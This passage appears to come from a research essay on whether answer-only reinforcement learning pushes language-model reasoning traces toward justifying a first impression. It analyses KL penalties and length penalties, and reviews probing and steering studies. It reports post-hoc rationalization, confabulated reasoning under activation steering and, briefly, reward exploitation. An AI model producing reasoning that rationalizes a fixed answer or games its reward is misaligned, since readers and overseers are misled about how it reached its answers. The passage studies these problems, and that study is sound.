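But they also prove that training finds the whole correct sequence with high probability if, at every step, the correct operation's ratio exceeds 1 by some fixed margin and every other operation's ratio is below 1. This must stay true as the model improves. The number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the sequence's length.

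The margin can be extremely small. In one example from Barzilai and colleagues, the model must determine whether an unknown subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, choosing at each step whether to count a bit. Any wrong subset still gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice helps only if all the other choices are correct too. With 20 bits and a model that starts by choosing at random, the ratio is about 1.000002. But they argue that in most reasoning problems, a correct step helps even when the rest of the trace has mistakes. If each wrong step halves the chance of success, the ratio is at least 2 however long the trace is.

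### How a weak model gets stuck

A correct step can even have a ratio below 1 if the model is likely to make a mistake afterward. In another example from Barzilai and colleagues, the question is either 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. Writing 1, 1 is always right. Writing 2, 2 is right only when the question is 1, and mixed pairs are always wrong.

Suppose the model writes 1 with probability 0.25 at each step. If it starts with 1, it succeeds only when the next digit is also 1, which happens 25 percent of the time. If it starts with 2, it writes another 2 75 percent of the time, and half of those responses are right, so it succeeds 37.5 percent of the time. Training therefore reinforces 2, and the model settles on a strategy that works for only half of the questions. A model that initially writes 1 more than a third of the time learns the perfect strategy instead.

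Weighing may have the same problem. Working out the bus's arrival time helps only if the model then works out the train's and compares them correctly. A model that often fails at those later steps may do better by arguing for its first impression. Training would then discourage the first step, and the model would get less practice at the later ones. If practice raised weighing's success rates in the break-even example from 85 and 50 percent to 97 and 90 percent, the threshold would rise from 0.79 to 0.99. A model that starts out bad at weighing could miss that improvement.

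The digit example is limited because its model must use the same probabilities whether the question is 1 or 2. A model that could tell the questions apart would learn to write 2, 2 for the first and 1, 1 for the second, and would always be right. As with selective weighing, the bad outcome depends partly on the model having to treat different questions the same way. A language model can usually tell which question it has been asked, so this outcome is most plausible where questions look alike but need different treatment.

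### Computation and length

Hard questions that need written computation strengthen the case for weighing. They raise $q_W$ relative to $q_J$ and usually lower $c$, since a first impression of a long calculation is rarely right. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school math competition. The model got 74 percent right in THINK mode and 17 percent in NO-THINK mode. The NO-THINK responses averaged about 2,700 tokens and contained some working, so the test compared more working with less, and the gap might be larger against no working.

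Length penalties, by contrast, favor justifying traces, because weighing usually takes more words. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every 100 tokens, weighing traces have 400 tokens, and justifying traces have 100. Weighing traces then lose an extra 0.03 on every question, which lowers the threshold in the break-even example from 0.79 to 0.74 before any division by the standard deviation. A token limit can have a larger effect. If it cuts off one in ten weighing traces before the answer but no justifying traces, the threshold falls to 0.67.

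Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, show how penalizing delay could eventually remove weighing that was useful at first. They study agents that can take "thought actions", which earn no reward and change nothing in the outside world. They prove that a policy improvement step switches to a thought action only if the agent can expect more reward after it. But if delayed rewards count for less, the optimal policy never includes thought actions, because the agent could immediately take whatever action the thinking would have led to.

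In the paper's illustration, an agent on a line of ten positions starts with a habit of walking away from its goal, but a single thought action switches it to walking toward it. After one round of learning, the agent thinks and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks without thinking first when it is near the goal, and after ten, it no longer thinks at any position.

This agent can learn the right move for every position, but a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its first word. It may learn to answer a familiar timetable question immediately, but it can't learn to do every long calculation that way. A length penalty would therefore tend to remove weighing first from questions that have become easy. On hard questions, some of the weighing would still add more reward than the penalty takes away.

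## What does KL regularization keep of human habits of justification?

A length penalty lowers the reward for long traces regardless of style, while KL regularization penalizes distance from the reference policy. Premise 5 is that the reference policy mostly writes justification and that training stays near it. The mathematics of the KL penalty shows how much of that style an ideally trained model would keep.

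The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference policy assign to each response. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over the trained model's responses. It is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take one question, and let $\tau$ be a trace, $a$ an answer and $R(a)$ the reward, which depends only on the answer. With $\beta$ now standing for the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

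$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\tau,a}\pi(\tau,a)\Big[R(a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau,a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau,a)}\Big].$$

To find the maximum, define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(\tau,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau,a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this definition for $R(a)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

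$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is 0, so the only best policy is $\pi^*$. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) reaches the same result with Lagrange multipliers and notes that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or an answer key.

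Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, with the reference policy as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. On this interpretation, an answer-only reward is evidence only about the answer.

A response that the reference policy would never write also has probability 0 under $\pi^*$. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use this to approximate sampling from $\pi^*$ without changing the language model. They draw several attempts at a task from the model, then repeatedly drop the unpromising ones and copy the promising ones. With enough sampling, this did better than their GRPO baselines.

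### Nine justifying traces for every weighing trace

The first consequence concerns traces that end in the same answer. All of them get the same factor, $e^{R(a)/\beta}/Z$, so their relative probabilities don't change:

$$\pi^*(\tau\mid a)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid a).$$

The best policy gives the right answer more often than the reference policy, but it keeps the reference policy's way of arguing for each answer. When it answers "the train", it argues for the train exactly as the reference policy does when giving that answer.

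The second consequence is that the overall mix of traces may change little. Suppose that on the timetable question the reference policy produces nine justifying traces for every weighing trace, and that 80 percent of justifying traces and 90 percent of weighing traces reach the right answer. Removing the wrong responses from a set of 100 leaves 72 justifying traces and 9 weighing ones. The odds of a justifying trace fall from 9:1 to 8:1, so 89 percent of the remaining traces are still justifying ones.

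That is the largest change the best policy can make with a reward of 0 or 1. In general, the odds of weighing against justifying are multiplied by

$$\frac{1-q_W+q_W\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-q_J+q_J\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

where $q_W$ and $q_J$ are the success rates under the reference policy. This factor is close to 1 under a strong penalty and approaches $q_W/q_J$ as the penalty weakens.

| Policy | Right answers | Justifying traces |
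|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 81% | 90.0% |
| Best policy, $\beta=1$ | 92% | 89.4% |
| Best policy, $\beta=0.5$ | 97% | 89.1% |
| Best policy, $\beta$ near 0 | 100% | 88.9% |

Accuracy rises by 19 points while the share of justifying traces falls by about one.

The same limit applies in the other direction. If justifying had the 90 percent success rate and weighing the 80 percent, the odds would rise from 9 to 1 to at most about 10 to 1. The formula therefore supports the claim that KL regularization preserves the habit of justifying, but gives little support to the claim that it makes the habit more common.

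The penalty also does not preserve justification where it fails badly. In the previous section's break-even example, on questions where the favored answer is wrong, justifying succeeds 2 percent of the time and weighing succeeds 50 percent of the time. With the same starting odds of 9 to 1, the best policy under a weak penalty would justify on only about 26 percent of its attempts at such a question.

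### What a change of style costs

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy at which a model can be perfectly accurate is the negative logarithm of the reference policy's accuracy. Here that is $-\log 0.81$, or about 0.21. The model reaches this minimum by dropping its wrong responses and keeping the mix of styles among its correct ones. A model that wrote only correct weighing traces would also be perfectly accurate, but its divergence would be at least $-\log 0.09$, or about 2.41, because the reference policy writes such traces only 9 percent of the time.

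Both models earn full reward, so only the KL penalty distinguishes them. Dymetman points out that infinitely many policies get every answer right, including one that always writes the same correct response, and that maximizing the reward alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the penalty selects the one that keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for correct responses.

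### If the success rates stay fixed

The limit of 8 to 1 assumes that training can separate the successful traces of each kind from the failures. If a question comes up repeatedly, the model can learn that the train is right and stop arguing for the bus. But a model that argues for its first impression on an unfamiliar question can't predict whether it is defending the wrong answer.

Suppose the model can change only how often it writes each kind of trace, while the success rates stay at 80 and 90 percent. The best policy has the same form as before, except that each kind's expected reward replaces the reward for a single response, as in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025). This policy multiplies the odds of weighing against justifying by $e^{(q_W-q_J)/\beta}$, which can be far larger than the ratio of the success rates.

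The result now depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the odds barely move, and 89 percent of the traces are still justifying traces. With $\beta=0.04$, the value *DeepSeekMath* used, the odds of justifying fall by a factor of about 12, and the share of justifying traces drops to 42 percent. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would lower that share further because it enlarges the difference in reward.

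*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. It treats training as a choice among strategies, each with a fixed reward, and shows that the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy once the gap between the two highest rewards is large enough relative to $\beta$. In the example here, 95 percent of the traces would be weighing traces once $\beta$ fell below about 0.019. But if justifying had the higher success rate, a weak penalty would let training remove most of the remaining weighing.

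Training without KL regularization can shift the odds further. Suppose each round keeps only the rewarded responses, trains the model to imitate them and starts the next round from the resulting model, which is roughly what STaR did. If every round uses new questions and the success rates stay at 0.9 for weighing and 0.8 for justifying, the odds shift toward weighing by a factor of 1.125 each round. Odds of 9 to 1 in favor of justifying become about even after 19 rounds. After 40 rounds, 7 or 8 percent of the traces justify.

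This happens only if the difference between the success rates lasts. If the model learns which traces succeed, the first round removes all the wrong responses and leaves odds of 8 to 1, so later rounds have nothing to remove.

| Odds of justifying to weighing, starting at 9 to 1 | Success rates stay at 80% and 90% | Model learns which traces succeed |
|---|---|---|
| KL regularization, $\beta=0.04$ | 0.74 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
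| Filtering and restarting | 1 to 1 after 19 rounds, then lower | 8 to 1 after one round, then no change |

A model is therefore most likely to keep the inherited style when it trains on the same questions until it has learned the answers. It is most likely to lose that style when it keeps getting new questions, justifying keeps failing on some of them, and the KL penalty is weak or absent.

Several rounds of GRPO with a fixed reference policy don't compound in this way. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that each round's best policy is the original reference policy with the probabilities of all correct responses multiplied by one factor and those of all wrong responses by another. These factors change as accuracy improves, but the relative odds of any two correct responses stay the same. The proof leaves out clipping and assumes that every round reaches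 its best policy exactly.

Developers can also change the reference policy during training. In one phase of its experiments, *ARMOR* (2026) used the best model so far as the reference policy instead of the initial model. After each such change, the KL penalty is measured from a model that has already shifted, so the shifts can add up again.

### Where real training departs from the formula

A language model can't represent every possible distribution over responses, and training may not find the best one it can represent. Fan says that practical algorithms need not reach the closed-form optimum. Dymetman argues that under a very weak penalty they may end far from it, because it is easy for a model to memorize a few correct responses and hard for it to spread its probability over all correct responses in the original proportions.

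Dymetman's demonstration uses sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a sequence as correct if its first and last digits match. The model predicts each digit from only the one before it, so it can't base the last digit on the first. At $\beta=0.2$, it put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating the previous digit. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97 percent on 000 alone. The six correct sequences with a different middle digit should together have had about half the probability, but they had almost none.

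In this experiment, the correct responses that were easiest to produce survived. A formulaic argument for a memorized answer might have the same advantage over a calculation, which has to be different for every timetable. This is a guess, since the experiment involved no reasoning, but if it is right, training could increase justification in a way the closed formula does not capture.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) address this problem by training the model directly toward the filtered reference policy, using a different distance measure that penalizes it more for abandoning correct responses. On a benchmark of formal mathematical proofs, their method solved a wider range of problems than earlier methods at comparable precision. If it works as intended, it would preserve inherited styles more reliably than ordinary KL regularization.

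Huang and colleagues report a similar narrowing in language models. They define a strategy as a group of traces that an update tends to strengthen or weaken together, and on a set of competition problems these groups mostly matched recognizable solution methods. Accuracy eventually collapsed in both model families they trained, under all five recipes they tested, including GRPO with a KL penalty. So a KL penalty doesn't guarantee that a mix of styles will survive. But these strategies were solution methods, and the study didn't measure whether any of them was one-sided.

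The penalty could also separate the trace from the answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that because GRPO's penalty adds up over tokens, changing a long trace incurs a larger penalty than changing the few tokens of the answer. Training would then change only the answer and leave the reasoning as it was, making traces irrelevant to the answers that follow them.

The KL penalty depends on how improbable the changes are under the reference policy, so the argument can't rest on the number of tokens changed. Suppose a trace shows that the bus arrives first, and the reference policy would then answer "the train" one time in a thousand. Always forcing that answer adds a divergence of $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. If the reference policy produces a weighing trace one time in ten, always choosing one at the outset adds only $\log 10$, or about 2.3, and the rest of the trace can follow the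 reference policy with no further penalty. Changing only the answer carries a small penalty only when the trace leaves the answer open. The closed formula already accounts for both options, and it leaves the traces that accompany each answer unchanged.

### Training without the penalty

Many recent training recipes omit the KL penalty. Dymetman notes that some researchers consider it needlessly conservative for long reasoning traces. *BFS-PO* (2026) describes the penalty's removal in DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, and includes experiments with DAPO. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because their two graphics processors didn't have enough memory to hold both the policy and the reference policy.

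Removing the penalty has risks. Mroueh cites earlier work in which models trained with weak regularization learned to exploit rewards for following checkable instructions. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing the average reward pushes a model to concentrate on a few outcomes, and the penalty only opposes this pressure. Without the penalty, nothing in the training objective favors the old mix of styles.

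Even without a KL penalty, a model may stay near its starting point. In on-policy training, the model learns from responses it has just written, so a style it rarely uses rarely gets credit. If one trace in ten is a weighing trace, 43 percent of groups of eight contain none. If one in a hundred is, 92 percent contain none. Those groups provide no direct comparison between the two styles.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports a broader tendency of this kind. It compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on new tasks and finds that, among the many policies that solve a task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends toward those that diverge little from the original model. The divergence is measured over everything the model writes, so it can be small even if the way the model argues changes noticeably. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the tendency can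 also fail late in training.

The second half of premise 5 is therefore plausible without a penalty, but only as an empirical tendency that developers would have to check for each training run. With a penalty, it holds to the extent that $\beta$ is large and training comes close to the best policy.

### Does human writing mostly justify?

The example's starting ratio of nine justifying traces to every weighing trace was invented. If the ratio had been even, the best policy would justify on at least 47 percent of its attempts. Most of what KL regularization preserves therefore depends on what the reference policy writes, which depends on the text it learned from. Korbak (2023), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, observes that models trained on Internet text absorb human flaws and biases along with human knowledge, and one-sided argument could easily be one of those flaws.

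Two well-known theories in psychology suggest that people often reason to justify conclusions they have already reached. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to persuade other people and for evaluating the arguments other people offer. People looking for arguments on their own tend to find support for what they already believe, which Mercier and Sperber say is to be expected if reasoning serves persuasion. Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) makes the related claim that a quick intuition usually produces a moral judgment and the reasoning comes afterward, much as a lawyer builds a case for a client.

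These theories describe how people reason, but a model learns from what people write, so studies of student essays are more relevant. Christopher Wolfe and Anne Britt (2008), in *The Locus of the Myside Bias in Written Argumentation*, had students research a proposal and write an essay for or against it. Many essays left out the other side, and the students' notes predicted this better than their search patterns. Instructions to do balanced research led students to include more of the opposing case. Michael Nussbaum and CarolAnne Kardash (2005) found that asking students to persuade a reader could reduce the number of counterarguments they wrote.

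One-sidedness in these essays depended partly on the assignment, so it isn't a fixed property of human prose. A model's writing also depends on its prompt. It may resemble an advertisement or an opinion column when the model is asked to recommend something, and a textbook when the model is asked to compare two timetables.

Published solutions seem to offer more evidence of justification, because people nearly always write them after finding the answer. They leave out the false starts. The biologist Peter Medawar made the same complaint about research articles in a 1963 talk, *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?* STaR's rationalization step produced training text in the same way, by giving the model the right answer and asking for a rationale.

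The author of a textbook knows that the train arrives at 9:10 before writing out the sum. But a model that has learned the form of the sum by imitation can apply it to a new timetable without knowing the result, and working through the sum can then change its answer. Text that only records a conclusion for its author can therefore work as a weighing trace when a model produces it.

Opinion columns and answers on advice sites often open with the verdict and then support it. A model that copies this order states its verdict in the first sentence, and whatever it writes afterward is likely to agree. Worked solutions usually put the answer last, so the evidence for premise 5 is much weaker for them than for writing that states its conclusion first.

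### Text that weighs and checks

People also leave written records of changing their minds. On the Reddit forum Change My View, users post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster marks the replies that changed their view. A model trained on whole threads learns to follow a claim with an objection and sometimes a concession, even if each participant argued for only one side. Mercier and Sperber's theory leads us to expect such exchanges, because they argue that people judge others' arguments more critically than their own, and that groups can therefore reason well where individuals don't. But a debate can still be a series of justifications if nobody concedes anything.

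Question-and-answer sites contain failed attempts at problems and replies that point out the mistakes. In discussions of bugs, programmers often propose a cause, test it and reject it. A model that imitates such text has a pattern for testing an answer and abandoning it.

Such text may be rare. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a language model to look for habits such as verification and backtracking in large collections of mathematical web pages, and found them infrequent even there. But a page with neither habit may contain a straightforward calculation or no argument at all, so it isn't necessarily one-sided. There doesn't seem to be a published count of justifying and weighing passages in pretraining text, so the claim that most of it is justification is only a reasonable guess.

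### When the reference policy has already changed

The reference policy in reinforcement learning is rarely a model trained only on ordinary human text. According to *BFS-PO*, it is usually the reasoning model before reinforcement learning. That model may already have had supervised training on long traces that include comparisons, checks and backtracking. For example, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of long traces before its main reinforcement learning stage. Even a few expert traces may change how a model reasons.

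Fan argues that methods that learn by reweighting a model's own samples practically require this sort of supervised training, because reweighting can do little with responses the model almost never writes. If the training shifts the ratio of justifying to weighing traces from 9:1 to 1:9, the KL penalty then helps preserve weighing. Even if justifying succeeded 90 percent of the time and weighing only 80 percent, in the version where the model learns which traces succeed, the best policy would still write about eight weighing traces for every justifying one.

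The reference policy can also learn the habit of justification from supervised traces. Developers often have another model write these traces and keep those that end in the right answer. If that model learned to argue for its first impressions, its one-sided traces pass the filter when their answers are right, and the student's reference policy learns a habit that came only partly from human writing.

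## Is the answer settled before the trace begins?

A model with a habit of one-sided writing can only defend an answer if it already favors one. Premise 1 is that it often does. Researchers can check this by asking the model to answer without a trace, or by examining its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. If the activations predict the final answer before the model has written any reasoning, the model probably already leans toward that answer.

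### Reading the answer in advance

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) examined five small instruction-following models that had not had reinforcement learning for long reasoning. The models were Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed from a described ordering, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon.

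They let each model write its trace and answer for 500 training questions, then grouped the recorded activations by the model's final answer. They subtracted the average of the "no" group from the average of the "yes" group to get a direction in activation space, called a difference-of-means probe. For a new question, the more closely the activations pointed in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicted "yes".

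They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random question whose final answer is "yes" above a random one whose final answer is "no". A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Task | Probe AUC across the five models | Average change in accuracy from writing a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
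| Sports plausibility | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 points |

The answer was easiest to predict on the tasks where a trace helped least. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65.4 percent without a trace to 89.6 percent with one, so it must have worked out many of its answers while writing the trace.

### Steering toward the opposite answer

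A probe can predict an answer the model hasn't settled on. In the timetable example, the activations at the end of the question probably encode that the train is faster, because the question gives both journey times. If the model usually answers with the faster vehicle, a probe could predict the final answer from that fact alone, even if the model later compares only arrival times.

Steering provides stronger evidence because it tests whether changing the activations changes the answer. Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it toward the opposite answer by adding a multiple of the probe direction to its activations at every token it generated. As a control, they added vectors of the same size in random directions orthogonal to the probe direction. Large random vectors flipped up to about half the answers, as we would expect if they reduced the model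 to guessing. Steering along the probe direction flipped more, and the difference was greatest in the two largest models.

The traces often changed along with the answers. After being pushed toward "yes" on a sports question, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, and they argue that it takes intact reasoning because the model has to choose falsehoods that fit its conclusion. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

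A language model sorted a random sample of 200 steered traces into 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments, 5 sound arguments, and 108 that combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow. The confabulations look like justification, but the last group, more than half the sample, looks more like impaired reasoning than a well-built case for a fixed answer.

The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly to write "yes" or "no". To test whether the model's initial leaning determines the answer, an experimenter would have to stop steering before the final answer. The existing results show that the direction affects answers, but they are weaker evidence that the activations at the colon do.

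Cox and colleagues also tried GPT-OSS 20B, which is trained to reason. Its AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly more answers than random pushes did. They suspect its answers depend more on the trace.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call an external tool. Probes predicted the decision before the trace began, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. At the strongest settings, steering flipped between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, while steering along a direction from an unrelated task flipped none.

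In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward calling a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models categorized the traces from this setting and agreed on 58 of the flipped decisions. In 53 of these, the trace contained invented facts or user intentions that supported the call. Steering away from calling a tool more often produced long hesitation.

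This steering also ran throughout the response, so it has the same limitation as the earlier experiment. At the strongest setting on that benchmark, steering toward calling a tool flipped 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it wrote a trace and 29 percent when it didn't. The trace may have helped the steering change the decision, or the longer response may have given the steering more tokens to act on.

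*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports another intervention, erasing the answer's direction from a model's activations. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 percent of cases on one task. The result is further evidence that such directions affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer was settled before the trace began.

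### Strong and weak first impressions

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the model's first impression from its outputs. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each option without a trace. They then measured the strength of the belief by its normalized entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i\log P_i$$

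Here $n$ is the number of options and $P_i$ is the probability of option $i$. Entropy is 1 when all the options are equally likely and 0 when one is certain, so low entropy means a strong belief. A model that gives the train 80 percent and the bus 20 percent has an entropy of 0.72. At 99 percent and 1 percent, its entropy is 0.08.

The detailed results come mainly from Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model had a strong belief, it wrote shorter traces, with more support for one answer and fewer reasons against the others. It was also more likely to state a verdict outright and to support the answer it had favored before writing. With a weaker belief, it more often ruled out options explicitly.

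A relevant and explicit trace also did more to raise the probability of the final answer when the model's initial belief was weak than when it was strong. When the model was confident in a wrong answer before the trace, its answer was often still wrong afterward.

We would expect these patterns from justification, but some of them can be explained without bias. When a question is easy, the model starts with a strong belief, needs only a short trace, and has little reason to discuss alternatives. Errors that remain after the trace are better evidence of bias, because a useful trace should have corrected some of them.

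### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the trace, the researchers predicted the model's final answer from its activations, made the model answer immediately, and had another language model look for an answer in the text so far.

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the first two methods were already accurate at the start, well before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90 percent or higher and never fell below that level. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Difficulty also depends on the model, since smaller models in the DeepSeek-R1 family settled on their MMLU answers later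 than the full model did.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) describes a puzzle in which Qwen3.5-4B had to follow a chain of rules to choose among several candidates. Before the trace began, a probe identified the final answer 17.8 percent of the time, which is about chance, yet the model's written reasoning led to the right answer 98.7 percent of the time. This suggests that the model may have settled little before the trace, although a different probe might have found more.

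Han and colleagues also warn that a probe placed inside a trace may detect the option the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. Just before the model named a wrong candidate in this puzzle, their probes identified that candidate 96.6 percent and the final answer only 22.1 percent of the time. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-8B, however, the final answer was easier to read than the next option, so the problem doesn't affect every probe. It is also less of a concern for probes that read activations before the trace begins.

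Not every simple decision is settled early. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, the AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the trace, barely above the 0.631 from text alone. It reached 0.976 only at the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that decisions about tool calls were settled early, so neither result can be assumed to hold for all yes-or-no decisions.

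Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer. On math, logic and science problems, the model usually settled on its final answer abruptly, often when just one more sentence of the trace was included. Gemma 4 26B typically reached this point 13 to 23 percent of the way through its trace, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 percent. These figures don't measure how often an answer is settled before the trace begins, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions the model answered correctly without one.

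### A favorite may be only a hypothesis

A critic can accept that models often have an early favorite and still reject the argument. A doctor who suspects pneumonia as soon as a patient coughs may order an X-ray to check, and the X-ray can show that the suspicion was wrong. Similarly, a model can begin by favoring the train, calculate both arrival times and switch to the bus.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the point at which the model's preference among the answers becomes stable. Measuring that preference before the trace begins can't show that it will last.

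A model may be honestly weighing its options even when its final answer can be predicted very accurately before the trace begins. Suppose its initial favorite is right on 95 percent of two-option questions. When the model writes traces that justify the favorite, it keeps that answer 98 percent of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. When it writes traces that weigh both options, it keeps 97 percent of right favorites and drops 90 percent of wrong ones, after some practice.

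| Kind of trace | Final answer matches the favorite | Wrong favorites abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying | 98% | 2% |
| Weighing | 93% | 90% |

A probe that read only the favorite would predict the final answer well in both cases. The two kinds of trace differ mainly on the 5 percent of questions where the favorite is wrong, so the difference barely shows up in an average over all questions.

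This reply works less well for the anachronism and social questions that Cox and colleagues used. With a trace, the models still got between 11 and 33 percent of those questions wrong, yet the probes predicted their answers almost perfectly, including most of the wrong ones. So the traces can't have corrected many initially favored wrong answers, except where the probes already predicted the correction. The critic can answer that some of these errors may come from ignorance, since a trace can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

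### Telling testing from justifying

One test is to put a contrary consideration into the trace and see whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues took correct responses and replaced their traces with slightly altered versions that implied the wrong answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect, this changed the answer 52 to 78 percent of the time, while removing the trace changed it only 2 to 14 percent of the time. The models could usually give the same answer without a trace, but they often changed it when the trace implied a different one. Cox and colleagues call such answers "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them. On social questions, the altered traces changed only 10 to 38 percent of the answers.

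Wan and colleagues ran a similar test by giving one model a trace written by another. They chose traces that contained enough information to answer the question but contradicted the reading model's initial belief. Models with strong initial beliefs adopted the trace's answer 38 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 57 to 83 percent for models with weak ones. Wan and colleagues emphasize the resistance, but even models with strong beliefs often switched to the trace's answer.

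A model that follows a contrary trace isn't always reasoning well. The altered traces in the Cox experiment contained mistakes, and a careful model would have noticed them and kept its answer. A better test, which neither study ran, would include both sound and faulty objections and check whether the model changes its answer more often for the sound ones.

In these experiments, the objection also comes from outside the model. A model might respond well to objections but never raise any itself, and the traces that Wan and colleagues studied contained fewer reasons against the alternatives when the model was confident. Experimenters therefore also need to measure how often the model raises a relevant objection unprompted. For example, they could change the train's departure to 9:05 and check whether the trace mentions that the bus is now the better choice.

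The other test compares how often a model drops the answer it initially favors when that answer is wrong and when it is right. Frequent switching isn't enough, since a model that changes its answer at random will also drop many wrong ones.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers before and after the trace, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions. Models trained only to follow instructions changed their answers 25 percent of the time and reasoning models 24 percent, but the reasoning models' changes were more often corrections. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces changed their answers 65 percent of the time and often corrected mistakes. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the trace was a rationalization, because the model may have considered alternatives and returned to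 its first choice.

Tracking the answer's probability during the trace can help show whether it was settled beforehand. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability of the eventual answer in a medical model before and after training on another model's traces. After that training, the answer's average probability before the trace fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and its average lowest point during the trace fell from 0.69 to 0.49. This counts against the idea that the model simply picked an answer and then justified it. A temporary drop could still come from an objection that the model raises only to dismiss, so the best evidence of testing is the model abandoning a wrong answer it initially favored, for a relevant reason.

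In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code and initially favored an answer that fit Python 2. Its confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent as it went through the options. It then identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. A probe applied at 90 percent confidence could have identified the wrong answer as the model's choice, even though the rest of the trace corrected it.

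### Whose first impression matters?

Premise 1 concerns the model before answer-only training. The main experiments by Cox and Wan come closest to measuring that model, because they didn't use reasoning models. The studies of DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models describe what happens after such training, so they can't show whether a model already favored its answers before training or learned during training to settle on them sooner.

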